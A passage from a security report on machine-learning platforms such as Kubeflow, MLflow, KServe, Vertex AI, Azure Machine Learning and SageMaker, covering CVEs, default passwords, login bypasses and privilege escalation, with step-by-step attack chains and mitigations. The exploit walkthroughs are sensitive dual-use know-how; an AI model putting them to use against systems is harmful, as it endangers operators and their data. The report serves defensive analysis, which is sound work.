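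By default, the Kubeflow dashboard was accessible only from inside the cluster, so users had to reach it through a tunnel. Microsoft believes some users exposed it to the internet to avoid this. Anyone who found an exposed dashboard could start containers, and Microsoft demonstrated two ways to do so. An attacker could create a notebook server with a malicious image, or run Python in an ordinary notebook and use the notebook's service account, which by default could start other containers in the same namespace.

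*New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* (Weizman, 2021) describes a second campaign, in May 2021, in which attackers used exposed dashboards to create pipelines that ran cryptocurrency-mining containers. The containers appeared on many clusters at once, which suggests that the attackers had already scanned the internet and made a list of targets. On each cluster they started at least one container to mine with the CPU and another to mine with the GPU. They also ran a container that collected information about the hardware.

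This time the attackers used official TensorFlow images and gave them a mining command to run. In 2020 Microsoft had advised operators to allow only trusted images, but that rule would probably have permitted these. TensorFlow containers are also common on machine learning clusters, so an administrator checking the images might not have noticed anything wrong. Weizman told operators to inspect the command each container ran as well as its image.

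Both campaigns aimed to use the victims' computing power. An attacker with the same access to the bank's dashboard could instead have submitted a pipeline that read the payment records.

### Request forgery and script injection in Kubeflow

Kubeflow has also had several implementation flaws that attackers could exploit. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-6570* describes one that let a user enter a web address where Kubeflow expected a namespace name. The server fetched that address and returned the reply, which gave the user access to internal systems. It also sent an authentication cookie with the request, so an attacker might steal a user's account. OSV's *CVE-2023-6570* (2023) gives the flaw a severity score of 6.5, which accounts for the theft of information but not for any ability to change anything. That seems too low, because someone with a stolen account could submit pipelines.

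The scores for Kubeflow's script-injection flaws may be too low for the same reason. OSV's *CVE-2023-6571* (2023) lists a reflected XSS flaw, in which the malicious script is usually part of a link and runs when the victim opens it. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-9526* (2024) covers a stored XSS flaw. Kubeflow didn't properly filter the description users can give a new pipeline, so a script in that field could run in the browser of a colleague who viewed it. Both flaws score 5.4 on version 3 of the CVSS scale, although INCIBE also gives the second a 7.1 on version 4. A script running in Kubeflow's pages could probably submit a pipeline as the logged-in user. JFrog's advice, based on Jupyter, to treat XSS in machine learning libraries as possible code execution applies equally well here.

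Korczynski and Korczynski found another request-forgery flaw in the function that creates a pipeline from a web address. Kubeflow's API server would fetch any address and, like MLflow's webhooks, didn't check where a redirect led. The auditors rated the flaw moderate. An attacker needs permission to create pipelines, which already lets them run code on the cluster, but the API server may be able to reach systems that the attacker's containers can't.

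The most serious of the published flaws can be exploited without such permission. OSV's *CVE-2026-54745* (2026), from August, has the maximum score of 10. The web interface of Kubeflow Pipelines included a proxy that forwarded requests to any address and returned the replies. The proxy did not check permissions, even with authorization turned on. In a full Kubeflow installation, the gateway should presumably still have required a login, but Kubeflow Pipelines can also run without the rest of the platform.

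The flaw gave an attacker more control than the redirect in MLflow's webhooks did, because Kubeflow's proxy let the attacker choose the request's type, headers and contents. In principle, the attacker could use this control to obtain and use the secret token for AWS's newer metadata service, so requiring the token may not have protected the server's cloud credentials.

Version 2.17.0 of Kubeflow Pipelines fixes the flaw. Kubeflow's 26.03.1 bundle contains version 2.16.1, so operators who installed it need to upgrade Pipelines separately. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-54745* (2026), a vulnerability tracker entry, records no exploitation and no exploit code in the public collections OffSeq had checked by 28 November.

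### What the 2025 audit covered

Korczynski and Korczynski reported 14 problems, three of them critical. Two of the critical ones were in the system that tests proposed changes to Kubeflow's own code. Like a pipeline service, this system runs programs that other people submit. When it tested changes to Trainer, Kubeflow's tool for large training jobs, it ran strangers' code while holding a GitHub access token. An attacker could have changed a test to reveal the token, and might then have taken over the project's code repository. For Pipelines, an attacker could hide a command in a branch name, and the test system would run it.

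The audit report marks only two of the 14 findings as fixed or resolved. In August 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which had paid for the audit, announced Kubeflow's promotion to its highest maturity level. Cloud Native Now later reported that the maintainers had addressed the findings. Eleven days after the announcement, OSV published the proxy flaw with a score of 10. OSV lists all earlier versions as affected, so the flaw was probably in the code the auditors examined, but it isn't among their findings. Two people reviewed six projects in about two months, so they could easily have missed it.

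### Malicious models in KServe and Seldon Core

Model-serving tools also run users' code, though less obviously, when they load a model that contains it. JFrog notes that uploading a new model almost always requires fewer permissions than changing an existing one. If a bank's marketing analyst can upload a customer-survey model to the server that also runs the fraud model, the bank depends on the server to isolate the two models from each other.

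JFrog tested malicious models in two tools, KServe and Seldon Core, and easily ran code in both. In KServe, each model ran in its own isolated container, so JFrog's code couldn't reach other models, datasets or the rest of the platform. To get further, an attacker would need a way out of the container, such as a flaw in the Linux kernel, which containers on the same machine share. Such flaws turn up regularly, so operators would have to keep their machines updated for the isolation to hold.

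Seldon Core also used a container, but put all the models in the same one. A malicious model could copy the others to an attacker's server or change the answers they gave. JFrog's example is a language model altered to recommend malware when someone asks for a good Python package. At the bank, the survey model could have altered the fraud model to approve certain payments, even though the analyst had no permission to edit it.

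These results date from August 2024, so operators should check whether their installed version of Seldon Core runs multiple models in the same container. If it does, anyone who can upload a model effectively has access to all the models in that container. Teams that don't trust each other's models would then need separate servers.

KServe's isolation protected running models from each other, but Korczynski and Korczynski later found a path traversal flaw in how it downloaded them. KServe chose where to save files from Google's cloud storage based on their names, which can contain `../`. In the auditors' test, a file in the storage bucket replaced a password file outside the model's folder. Kubeflow Pipelines had a similar flaw in the program that fetches artifacts for each step. In both cases the attacker needed only permission to change files in the bucket, not an account on the cluster.

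## How far vendors have added authentication

A stranger could exploit many of the flaws described so far because the server didn't require a login. Most of these platforms now offer one, but the operator may have to turn it on, some endpoints may not check it, and a logged-in user may be able to read or change other people's work. MLflow has had all three problems.

### MLflow's optional login

MLflow's login, `basic-auth`, is off by default, even in current versions. According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, an operator who wants to enable it must install extra packages, set a secret key and add an option to the command that starts the server. Users then enter a username and password in the browser, and training scripts send them with each request.

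Restarting the MLflow server without the option turns the login off again, although the accounts stay in the database. If someone at the bank left the option out when rewriting the start-up script, the training scripts would probably keep working, so staff would have little reason to notice.

The login is also fairly crude. It doesn't limit failed attempts, so an attacker can keep guessing passwords. Users can log out only by closing the browser, and scripts can read the password from an unencrypted file. In April 2025 Peter Girnus of the Zero Day Initiative reported that MLflow accepted weak passwords, and the initiative's *MLflow Weak Password Requirements Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) links to a fix. The fix evidently didn't cover password changes, because MLflow extended its password rules to them only in version 3.17.0, in October 2026, according to the release notes on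 Releasebot.

A company that wants to use its own login system can replace MLflow's password check with a custom function. The example supplied with MLflow isn't intended for production, so the company would have to write and maintain its own function.

MLflow long labelled `basic-auth` experimental. MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* gives this as the reason version 3.13 could remove the old permission commands without first warning users. If the bank had automated its permissions with those commands, it would have had to rewrite that code before upgrading.

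### What the host and origin checks add

MLflow 3.5.0 added several protections that are on by default, even on a server without a login. One is the check on the Host header that blocks DNS rebinding. Another limits which websites' scripts can use MLflow through a visitor's browser, and by default allows only pages served from the visitor's own machine. A third stops browsers from displaying MLflow pages inside another site's page. This prevents clickjacking, in which an attacker places an invisible MLflow page over a harmless one, so that a visitor trying to close an advertisement instead clicks a button that deletes an experiment.

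These checks restrict what a malicious website can do through somebody's browser, but they don't identify the person sending a request, so they can't replace a login. An attacker who can connect to the bank's server directly can write a program that puts any host name in the Host header, including one the server accepts.

These protections also depend on how the operator runs MLflow. According to MLflow, they work only with uvicorn, the default web server since version 3.5.0. An operator that set options for another server, Gunicorn, years ago and kept them could upgrade to 3.5.0 and get none of the protections. MLflow also instructs operators to turn off clickjacking protection if they want to show its pages inside a Jupyter notebook on another domain. Any site can then embed those pages.

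### The default administrator password

Until September 2026, an operator who turned on MLflow's login for the first time got an account named `admin` with the password `password1234`. Both were in MLflow's public source code and its documentation, which told operators to change the password. The password has 12 characters, the minimum MLflow recommended elsewhere in its documentation, so enforcing a 12-character minimum would not have rejected it.

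An administrator has unrestricted access to everything on the server. If a server still had the default password, the login would have given little protection against the webhook flaw that attackers exploited in August 2026, because anyone could log in as an administrator and use webhooks.

Girnus reported the default password to MLflow in October 2025, and the flaw became CVE-2026-2635 the following February. Snyk's *Use of Default Credentials Affecting mlflow package* (2026) lists every version from 2.3.2 as affected. Zero Day Initiative warns in *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) that an attacker could use the default account to run code, but doesn't explain how.

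Sources disagree about when MLflow fixed this. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) lists a test release of version 3.8.0 as the fix and links to a pull request (a proposed code change). That pull request didn't remove the password, which was still in the source code in late April 2026, two months after version 3.10.0 came out. GitLab lists the same test release as the fix for CVE-2026-2033, the path traversal flaw that the Zero Day Initiative had published six days earlier, so someone may have confused the two flaws.

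Gopinath (2026), in *The Password Was “password1234”. It Was Shipped That Way on Purpose*, describes how MLflow's maintainers came to change the software. He analysed its source code and filed nine security reports between 27 and 30 April, including one about the password. He heard nothing until he emailed Databricks on 8 May. A maintainer began reviewing the reports that evening, and 26 minutes later all nine were closed and five pull requests were open.

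The maintainers did not accept that the default password was a remote vulnerability, because an operator had to turn on the login and then ignore the documented instruction to set a different password. They held "the deploying admin, not an external attacker" responsible, and argued that the severity score of 9.8 did not apply because it assumes that an attacker needs no privileges.

Gopinath replied that this confuses the operator's mistake with what the attacker needs. Once a server is running with the default password, a stranger can log in without having been given an account. He is right about the score, because that part of CVSS measures the privileges an attacker must already have. The maintainers have a better case on blame, since the documentation was clear. But operators who turn on a login want one, and until then MLflow did not warn them at start-up that they still had to change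 the default password.

MLflow's maintainers conceded that criticism of the missing warning about the default password was "a fair point". Version 3.12.0 displays a warning at start-up if the configured password is still `password1234`. However, MLflow uses the configured password only when it first creates the administrator's account. If an administrator edited the configuration file later, the warning would presumably disappear while `password1234` still worked.

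Version 3.16.1, released on 17 September 2026, removed the default password. Its release notes cite the same GitHub advisory as GitLab's entry for CVE-2026-2635, and the Zero Day Initiative updated its own advisory in October to name this version as the fix. Scanners may still miss the flaw in earlier versions. One that used the GitLab entry as it stood in May would treat version 3.10.0 as safe. OSV's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) lists only version 3.4.0 as affected, perhaps because Girnus tested that version.

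Upgrading probably doesn't change an existing account. If the bank first turned on the login in 2024 and never changed the password, `password1234` may still work on its server after the upgrade. The bank needs to change the password as well.

### How CVE-2026-2652 bypassed the login

MLflow's server uses two web frameworks, which are libraries that route web requests to the right part of a program. Flask handles the older endpoints and FastAPI handles many of the newer ones. Each needs its own code to check logins. In versions up to 3.9.0, the login check for FastAPI covered only some of its endpoints, so people could use the others without logging in, even on a server with authentication turned on.

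Safe Security's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026) explains the mistake:

1. A request without a password arrives at one of the endpoints for background jobs. Code that runs before every FastAPI endpoint looks for the permission check that applies to the request's path.
2. The function that selects the check covers only paths beginning with `/gateway/`, which belong to MLflow's service for calling language models. For any other path it returns nothing.
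3. The calling code treats this empty result as a sign that Flask handles the path and will check the login there. It lets the request through.
4. FastAPI handles the job endpoints itself, so Flask's check never runs. The server carries out the request.

This design was safe while Flask handled everything outside the gateway, but MLflow's developers later added other FastAPI endpoints without matching checks. The resulting flaw affected only servers that ran on uvicorn, but uvicorn had been the default since version 3.5.0.

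The unprotected endpoints included those for jobs, the MLflow Assistant and traces, which are records of the steps an AI application takes to answer a request. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026), an attacker could submit jobs, read their results, cancel them and add false traces to an experiment. Teams use traces to judge how well an application works, so false ones could hide a fault or make a good version look bad.

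Safe Security, a security company, tested this on MLflow 3.9.0. A Flask endpoint rejected a request without a password, but the job search endpoint accepted one. The trace endpoint returned an error about the data's format instead of requiring a login. That shows the request had got past the login check, although Safe Security didn't go on to insert a false trace. The company also suggests that an attacker could use false traces to get a malicious model promoted to production, which would work only in an organisation that promotes models automatically on the basis of traces.

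CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* reports attacks on this flaw since July 2026. It argues that the flaw was worse than having no authentication, because an administrator who saw a login page would assume that the server was protected. That is a little too strong, because the login still protected the Flask endpoints, including those that delete experiments or move the `champion` alias, which a server with no login leaves open. But false confidence in the login could have led some operators to put servers on the internet that they would otherwise have kept private.

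Version 3.10.0, released in February 2026, added checks for all three groups of endpoints. CrowdSec notes that GitHub's advisory lists 3.11.0 as the first fixed version, and recommends that version to operators who can install it.

### CVE-2026-0545 and running code through jobs

CVE-2026-0545 concerns the same job endpoints. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0545* (2026), an attacker could use them to run code on the server if the operator has enabled job execution and put at least one function on the allowlist of functions that the server may run as jobs. The attacker can't supply a new function, so the danger depends on what the listed functions do. One that runs operating-system commands would let a stranger take over the server, while one that calculates an accuracy score might only waste computing time.

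These conditions explain why the severity scores differ. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-0545* rates the attack as difficult and gives a score of 8.1, the same as the official record, while NVD rates it as easy and gives 9.8. NVD's score is reasonable for a server that already allows a dangerous function, but it overstates the danger to most other servers.

Red Hat recommends disabling job execution on servers that can't be upgraded. This should prevent an attacker from running code through a job, but it doesn't protect the trace endpoint, which was open because of the same mistake.

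### Refusing requests by default

The repair in 3.10.0 added the missing endpoints to the list of those with checks, but a developer who added another endpoint and forgot its check could have caused the same problem again. In version 3.16.0, in September 2026, MLflow made the server fail closed, which means that with the login on, it refuses any request for which it finds no check.

The release notes list changes that prepared for this by adding checks to endpoints, including those for evaluation datasets, jobs and gateway budgets. Without the checks, those endpoints would have stopped working for ordinary users. The developers still missed something, and version 3.16.1 had to restore the web pages for non-administrators. Users now complain when a check is missing, which is much better than having an open endpoint that only an attacker notices.

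Failing closed doesn't help when a check exists but examines the wrong thing. The release notes for 3.17.0 cite at least 13 security advisories, about half of which concern permissions or passwords. In one case, a request to create a model version could identify a training run in either a `run_id` or a `runId` field, but the permission check apparently read only one of them. A user could presumably have used the other field to specify a run they weren't allowed to use.

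MLflow 3.18.0 fixed several more mismatches. The code that uploads artifacts could use a different run identifier from the one whose permissions the server had checked, which might have let a user write to somebody else's run. Some databases also ignore case, so they treat `Fraud-Model` and `fraud-model` as the same model, but MLflow's permission check had treated them as different names. These mistakes resemble those behind many of MLflow's path traversal flaws.

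### What a logged-in user can reach

A login keeps strangers out but doesn't by itself separate the bank's fraud team from its marketing team. On an MLflow server with `basic-auth`, every user can read every experiment and registered model unless the operator changes the default permission. Read access to a model includes its download location, so a marketing analyst with a new account could copy the fraud model but couldn't replace it without further permission.

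Some endpoints did not enforce the permissions that operators had set. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-15381* (2026), MLflow had no permission checks on its endpoints for traces and assessments, which are judgements about the quality of an application's answers. A user barred from an experiment could still read information about its traces and add assessments to them. If a bank used MLflow to monitor a customer-service chatbot, anyone with an account could have read information about the chatbot's traces or marked its answers as good.

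GitLab's *CVE-2026-3198* (2026) describes a similar omission in MLflow 3.9.0, whose gateway stores the secrets that applications use to call language models. The server used a table to match each type of request to a permission check, but the table left out three that list the gateway's contents. Any logged-in user could therefore list all the stored secrets, endpoints and model definitions.

MLflow 3.13 added roles, which make permissions easier to manage. Previously, an administrator had to give each user access to each experiment or model separately. Now the administrator can define a role, such as fraud analyst, that covers many experiments and models, and assign users to it through a web page.

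Roles can add to the default permission but can't reduce it. If the bank gave the marketing analyst a role that covered only marketing experiments, the analyst could still read the fraud team's work. To prevent this, the bank would have to change the default to no permissions or use a denial, which MLflow added in 3.17. A denial takes precedence over ordinary permissions, so a role can let its members edit every experiment except number 42, or read experiments without seeing their traces. Before 3.17, anyone who could read an experiment could read everything in it.

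MLflow attaches a denial to a model's name, so renaming the model can undo the denial. Suppose the bank denied the marketing team access to `fraud-model` and someone then renamed the model `payments-model`. The denial would stay with the old name, and the marketing team could read the model again. Version 3.18.0 prevents this by blocking a rename while any role has a permission or denial attached to the model's exact name.

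A company can also divide a server into workspaces, which hold each team's experiments, models and files. MLflow's *Workspaces* says they are off by default. Turning them on also makes the server choose where an experiment's files go and reject any location supplied by a user. This helps because several of the 2024 path traversal attacks began with an artifact location supplied by the attacker.

MLflow warns that workspaces are "not a hard isolation boundary" and advises organisations that need strict separation to run separate servers. This advice is sensible because all the workspaces on a server share one program and usually one set of storage credentials, so a single missed permission check could expose every team's data.

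### Comparison with other platforms

OpenShift AI, Red Hat's machine learning platform, includes a version of MLflow that uses Kubernetes to control access instead of `basic-auth`. According to Red Hat's *About MLflow*, the server checks with Kubernetes whether the user may make each API request. It identifies the user by the token sent with the request rather than by a username header, which two of Kubeflow's services relied on.

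| Platform | Is a login required by default? | Do all parts of the server check it? | How are users separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow, open source | No | With the login on, version 3.16.0 and later refuse requests that have no matching check | Everyone can read everything unless the operator changes the default; workspaces are optional |
| MLflow in OpenShift AI | Yes | The server checks every API request with Kubernetes | One workspace per OpenShift project |
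| ClearML, open source | No | The file server has checked since version 1.16.0, unless the operator turns this off | Workspaces |
| Kubeflow | Depends on the installation | A gateway checks the login, and services behind it may rely on the gateway | Namespaces, each with one owner |

Open-source MLflow and ClearML both leave the operator to set up a login. This suits someone working alone on a laptop, who doesn't need a password, but it is a poor default for a server that other machines can reach.

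Vendors also differ in which protections they charge for. MLflow includes roles in its free version. ClearML offered authentication for its file server only to paying customers until June 2024. A team that wants to host Weights & Biases itself must pay for the enterprise edition.

Paying for a managed service doesn't guarantee that its permissions work, as the flaw in ZenML Cloud showed. Even permissions that work can be too broad. In OpenShift AI, anyone who can edit a project automatically gets the matching permission in MLflow. If the bank gave a web developer edit rights to the fraud team's project so that they could restart an application, the developer could also change the team's models.

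## Privilege escalation in managed cloud platforms

A managed cloud platform can give a user narrow permissions and then run the user's code under an account with much wider ones. Suppose a bank runs its machine learning on one of the large clouds, and a marketing analyst is allowed to submit training jobs but not to open the fraud team's storage. When the analyst submits a job, the platform starts a machine for it and attaches a service account that can open every bucket in the bank's cloud project. The analyst's code can request that account's credentials from the metadata service and use them to read the fraud team's payment records.

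This is privilege escalation, because the analyst ends up with permissions the bank never meant to grant. The newer version of AWS's metadata service wouldn't prevent it, because the analyst's code runs on the machine and can obtain the secret token in the normal way.

### When AWS checks a role

Cloud providers have controls that are meant to stop users from gaining the permissions of a more powerful account. On AWS, a user needs the PassRole permission to assign a role to a machine. Grzelak points out in *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles* that AWS checks this permission only when someone sets the role. A user who later changes the machine's code can use the role without having PassRole.

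In SageMaker, a user who can stop, update and restart a colleague's notebook server can attach a "lifecycle configuration", a set of scripts that run when the server starts. The scripts have all the permissions of the server's role.

Grzelak hesitates to call this a vulnerability and sees it more as an unfortunate result of AWS's design. He advises customers to treat permission to change start-up code as permission to run anything under the role. That is a good rule for Google's and Microsoft's platforms too, although it isn't always obvious which permissions let a user change the code.

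### Training jobs and deployed models on Vertex AI

The Hacker News (2024) reported in November that Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found two escalation flaws in Google's Vertex AI. The first attack in Unit 42's *ModeLeak* needs only `aiplatform.customJobs.create`, the permission to create custom training jobs:

1. The attacker builds a container image with a back door and submits a training job that uses it.
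2. Vertex AI runs the job in a tenant project, which Google manages on the customer's behalf. The job runs under the Custom Code Service Agent, a service account that Google also manages.
3. Through the back door, the attacker gets this account's credentials from the metadata service.
4. The attacker uses the credentials in the customer's own project.

Unit 42 could then read, change and delete all the project's storage buckets and open every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

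In the second attack, Unit 42 altered a model so that deploying it gave the researchers a command line inside its container. The container used a different service account, whose read-only access was enough to copy every other model running in the project. The copies included adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model, even though Google's console didn't let users export those models.

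In JFrog's test of Seldon Core, a malicious model could reach the other models because they shared a container. On Vertex AI, the models had separate containers, but one service account could read all the models.

Google fixed both flaws, but the second fix seems to have been incomplete. In *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026) obtained credentials for the same type of account in a different way and could again read models from other deployments.

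### Vertex AI's service agents in 2026

*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) reports another flaw involving the Custom Code Service Agent, which Google attached to Ray clusters on Vertex AI. A user with the read-only Viewer role could take over the agent. Google's web console showed viewers a link to a command line with full administrator rights on the cluster's main machine. From there, a viewer could get the agent's credentials from the metadata service. Google had restricted these credentials, so the researchers couldn't use them to change anyone's permissions, but they could still read and write storage buckets and BigQuery data.

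Google replied that the service was "working as intended", but asked its product team to consider a fix. Shparaga and Hasson, of the security company XM Cyber, call the service account a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. They have the better argument, because if the bank gave an auditor a role called Viewer, it wouldn't expect the auditor to be able to overwrite the fraud team's data.

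Google gave the same answer about their second finding, which was in Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents. A user with permission to update an agent could put malicious code in one of its tools, such as a currency converter. When someone next used the tool, the code ran under another default account, the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. This account could read users' chats with agents, the agents' stored memories and the project's storage buckets. The attacker needed no storage permissions, because Agent Engine accepted the new code from a public bucket in anyone's account.

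Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, covers the same service account. Unit 42 deployed a malicious agent and used the account to read every bucket in the customer's project and private container images belonging to Google. Altering Google's production images might have endangered other customers, but Google confirmed that the account could not do this. The credentials were also broad enough in principle to cover Gmail and Google Drive, but by default the account had no permission to open them.

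After Unit 42's report, Google explained the accounts in its documentation and changed how developers deploy agents. It also advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own. Unit 42 doesn't say that Google reduced the default account's permissions, so customers who still use it should check what it can read.

Google patched a privilege escalation flaw, CVE-2026-2244, in Vertex AI Workbench, its managed notebook service. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22149 · Google · Google Cloud Vertex Ai Workbench* (2026), an attacker could use a built-in start-up script to obtain other users' access tokens. The flaw affected versions from before 30 January 2026.

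### Storage access on Azure Machine Learning

On Azure Machine Learning, an attacker could start with no machine learning permissions at all. Orca Security, a cloud security company, created a test user who could only read and write files in a workspace's storage account, which is Azure's container for stored data. Azure kept the scripts that start each pipeline step in the same place. The attack, which Orca disclosed in 2025, went as follows:

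1. The user finds the script for one step of a scheduled pipeline and overwrites it.
2. At the next scheduled run, Azure runs the new script on the workspace's compute instance, a machine that Microsoft manages.
3. The script uses the permissions of the identity attached to that machine.
4. Azure saves the script's output to a log in the storage account, where the user can read it.

Orca's first script printed a secret from the workspace's key vault, a store for credentials. An attacker's further access depended on the machine's managed identity, Azure's equivalent of a service account. When Orca gave the machine an identity with access to a key vault outside the workspace, the script could read that vault too.

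The worst result came from single sign-on (SSO), which was on by default and let code on the machine act as the machine's owner. In Orca's test, that person held the Owner role for the whole Azure subscription, so could change other people's roles. The script used this access to give the test user the same role.

Microsoft told Orca that this was intended behaviour, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the compute instance. It had reasoned similarly about an earlier Orca report on Azure storage and Azure Functions. In that case, Microsoft (2023) accepted that customers can grant overly broad permissions and that someone might abuse them, but concluded that this was not a security issue.

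Orca replied that the attack worked with default, supported settings. It also argued that reading a key vault outside the workspace went beyond the boundary Microsoft had described.

Microsoft's rule is reasonable up to a point, and it resembles Grzelak's advice about start-up code. But if the bank hired a contractor to tidy up stored files, it would have little reason to suspect that the contractor could become an Owner of its subscription. The rule also doesn't justify letting a script from storage run with the machine owner's permissions.

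Microsoft changed Azure to run jobs from a snapshot of each component's code, so overwriting a script in storage no longer affects existing jobs. Microsoft also documented its rule and promised to turn SSO off by default in a future version of the API.

The snapshots may not protect notebooks, which Azure also keeps in the storage account. According to NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)*, an attacker who can write to the account can add a cell to someone's notebook and hide its code and output. The cell runs when the owner next runs the whole notebook, or automatically if the notebook is on a schedule.

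NetSPI, a security-testing company, also found that a user with the Reader role could get the storage account's keys from one of Azure's endpoints and use them to change the notebooks. Microsoft promptly fixed this flaw. It therefore seems to fix permission checks that fail, but leaves customers to deal with overly broad permissions that work as intended.

Microsoft has issued CVEs for other failed checks. GCVE's *CVE-2025-49746* (2025) describes one that let a user with an account gain further permissions in Azure Machine Learning. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two spoofing flaws in the service's notebooks, which stack.watch's *Microsoft Azure Machine Learning* lists. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-33833* (2026) gives one of them a severity score of 8.2. An attacker could exploit that flaw without an account, but only if a user took some action.

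### The default role in SageMaker

AWS itself wrote the role that caused a similar problem in SageMaker. According to Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles*, a customer who chose the Quick Setup option got a role that could list, read and write every S3 bucket in the account. Aqua, another cloud security company, showed how a stranger could exploit this:

1. The attacker publishes a model on Hugging Face that includes a Python file for loading the model and making predictions.
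2. A SageMaker user imports and deploys the model, and SageMaker runs the file under the default role.
3. The attacker's code finds the buckets where AWS Glue, a data-preparation service, keeps its scripts. It adds a back door to each script.
4. When a Glue job next runs one of the scripts, the back door sends the job's credentials to the attacker.

Turning off the Hugging Face option that allows a model to run its own code wouldn't have helped, because the option doesn't apply to SageMaker's own loading process.

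Glue's default role also had full access to S3. An attacker with this role could alter the templates that administrators use to set up cloud resources, adding a role with administrator rights. If someone with enough permissions then deployed an altered template, the attacker could take over the whole account.

AWS told Aqua that SageMaker and Glue were "operating as expected", but it narrowed the default roles for both services. AWS presumably meant that the services had enforced their roles correctly. The roles were still too broad, and customers hadn't written them.

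Access to services other than storage may be a concern too. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* describes a default role that also gives access to Glue and to Lambda, which runs short programs on demand.

### Readable signing keys in SageMaker

In 2026, AWS disclosed three related flaws in SageMaker's Python SDK, the library that data scientists use to send models and jobs to the service. The library stores pickles in S3 and protects them with an HMAC, a fingerprint calculated from the file and a secret key. Someone who replaces the file needs the key to calculate the new fingerprint, so an HMAC should be a stronger defence than ClearML's ordinary hash. However, the library left the key where other users could read it.

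AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) reports that SageMaker included the key used to fingerprint a model in the details it returned about the deployed model. A user who could view those details and write to the model's S3 folder could replace the model with a malicious pickle and give it a valid fingerprint. The SageMaker library's code for Triton, a model server, didn't check fingerprints, so an attacker needed only write access to the folder.

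AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (September 2026) describes the same mistake in pipelines. Anyone who could view a pipeline's definition could read the key, and if they also had write access to S3, they could run code in another user's pipeline. As with Ray on Vertex AI, a seemingly read-only permission helped users take control of a resource.

Version 3 of the library now signs pipeline code with a private key that stays on the data scientist's computer. The pipeline definition contains only the matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one.

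### Predictable bucket names

An attacker with no permissions in the victim's cloud account can sometimes exploit a managed service by predicting the name of a bucket and creating it before the victim does.

Aqua Security's *Bucket Monopoly* describes a flaw in SageMaker Canvas, a tool for building models without writing code. Canvas kept its files in a bucket named with a fixed prefix, the region and the customer's AWS account number. If a bank had never used SageMaker in Frankfurt, an attacker could create a bucket with the name Canvas would use for the bank there, and open it to everyone. Once the bank started using Canvas in Frankfurt, Canvas would save the bank's datasets in that bucket, and the attacker could copy or alter them.

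Aqua reported the flaw in February 2024, and AWS confirmed a fix on 25 March. Aqua thinks customers should keep their account numbers secret, while AWS doesn't consider them sensitive. AWS's view is more practical. Aqua found many thousands of these numbers on public websites, so a service shouldn't rely on their secrecy.

Google's Python library for Vertex AI had the same flaw two years later. Hadad of Unit 42 found it in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0. If a user didn't specify a bucket name for a model upload, the library generated one from the project's identifier and region. It checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it.

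An attacker who had already created the bucket would receive the model and have about 2.5 seconds to replace it before Google's service account read it. Hadad's automated function substituted a malicious pickle in about 1.4 seconds. When the customer deployed the model, the pickle sent Hadad the service account's credentials, which gave access to other deployed models and to the names of the customer's BigQuery tables.

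The attack worked only if the default bucket for that region didn't exist yet. Google added random text to the bucket name in version 1.144.0 and an ownership check in version 1.148.0, which came out in April 2026. The ownership check serves the same purpose as MLflow's optional setting for S3.

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe an almost identical flaw, CVE-2026-2473, in Vertex AI Experiments, Google's experiment tracker. Google had fixed that flaw by version 1.133.0, so the same mistake remained in the library's model upload code after Google had corrected it for experiments. Reused names in cloud model catalogues can create a similar danger.

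### What remains the customer's job

Moving to a managed service would protect the bank from many of the attacks that threaten its own server. These services require a cloud login, so a stranger can't find one on the internet and submit a job, as attackers did with Kubeflow dashboards. The provider also fixes flaws in the parts it hosts. The bank would have had nothing to install for CVE-2025-49746, for example, because that flaw was in a service that only Microsoft runs.

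Apart from the attacks on bucket names, most of these escalations begin with an employee's or contractor's account, a stolen login, or a malicious model that someone deploys. The damage then depends largely on roles and storage permissions. The customer has to manage these and update the libraries on its own computers.

| Problem | What the provider changed | What the customer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
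| Ray on Vertex AI | Nothing, as of January 2026 | Let only people who need the cluster's computing power view it |
| Agent Engine on Vertex AI | Documentation and deployment process | Replace the default service account with a narrower one |
| Bucket names in the Vertex AI library | Random names and an ownership check | Upgrade to 1.148.0 or later |
| Pipeline scripts on Azure Machine Learning | Jobs run from snapshots | Restrict write access to storage and turn off SSO |
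| SageMaker's default role | Narrower permissions | Narrow roles that already exist |
| SageMaker's signing keys | New versions of the library | Upgrade, rebuild affected models and update saved pipelines |

Providers can fairly expect customers to manage the permissions that customers choose to grant. This is less fair when the provider created the account, chose its permissions and attached it automatically, because the customer may not know the account exists. AWS handled this reasonably well by emailing customers whose existing roles were still too broad.

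The bank would still have to do this work if it ran its own software in the cloud. Aqua found that Ray, when installed on AWS, also creates a role with full access to S3. Ray's maintainers had not replied to Aqua's report by the time Aqua published its findings.

Unit 42 recommends keeping development and production separate. The bank could go further and give the fraud and marketing teams separate cloud projects, since the default accounts on Vertex AI generally get their permissions within one customer project. On Azure, it should avoid making senior administrators the owners of machines that run other people's code, because with SSO on, a script on such a machine could use an administrator's permissions across every team's work.

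## What an intruder can take: credentials, datasets and weights

Cloud permissions matter just as much when the bank runs its own tracking server. Suppose an intruder has exploited one of MLflow's path traversal or request-forgery flaws and can now run commands under the server's account. The fraud team's full payment records are in a bucket that MLflow never uses. Whether the intruder can read them depends on what the credentials on the machine allow.

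### From the server to the artifact store

An intruder would look first for credentials in the server's environment variables and configuration files. If the bank uses PostgreSQL, the command that starts MLflow contains the database's username and password. Some operators also put storage keys in environment variables. On Linux, a running program's start-up command and environment variables appear as files, so an intruder who can read files but not run commands may still get them.

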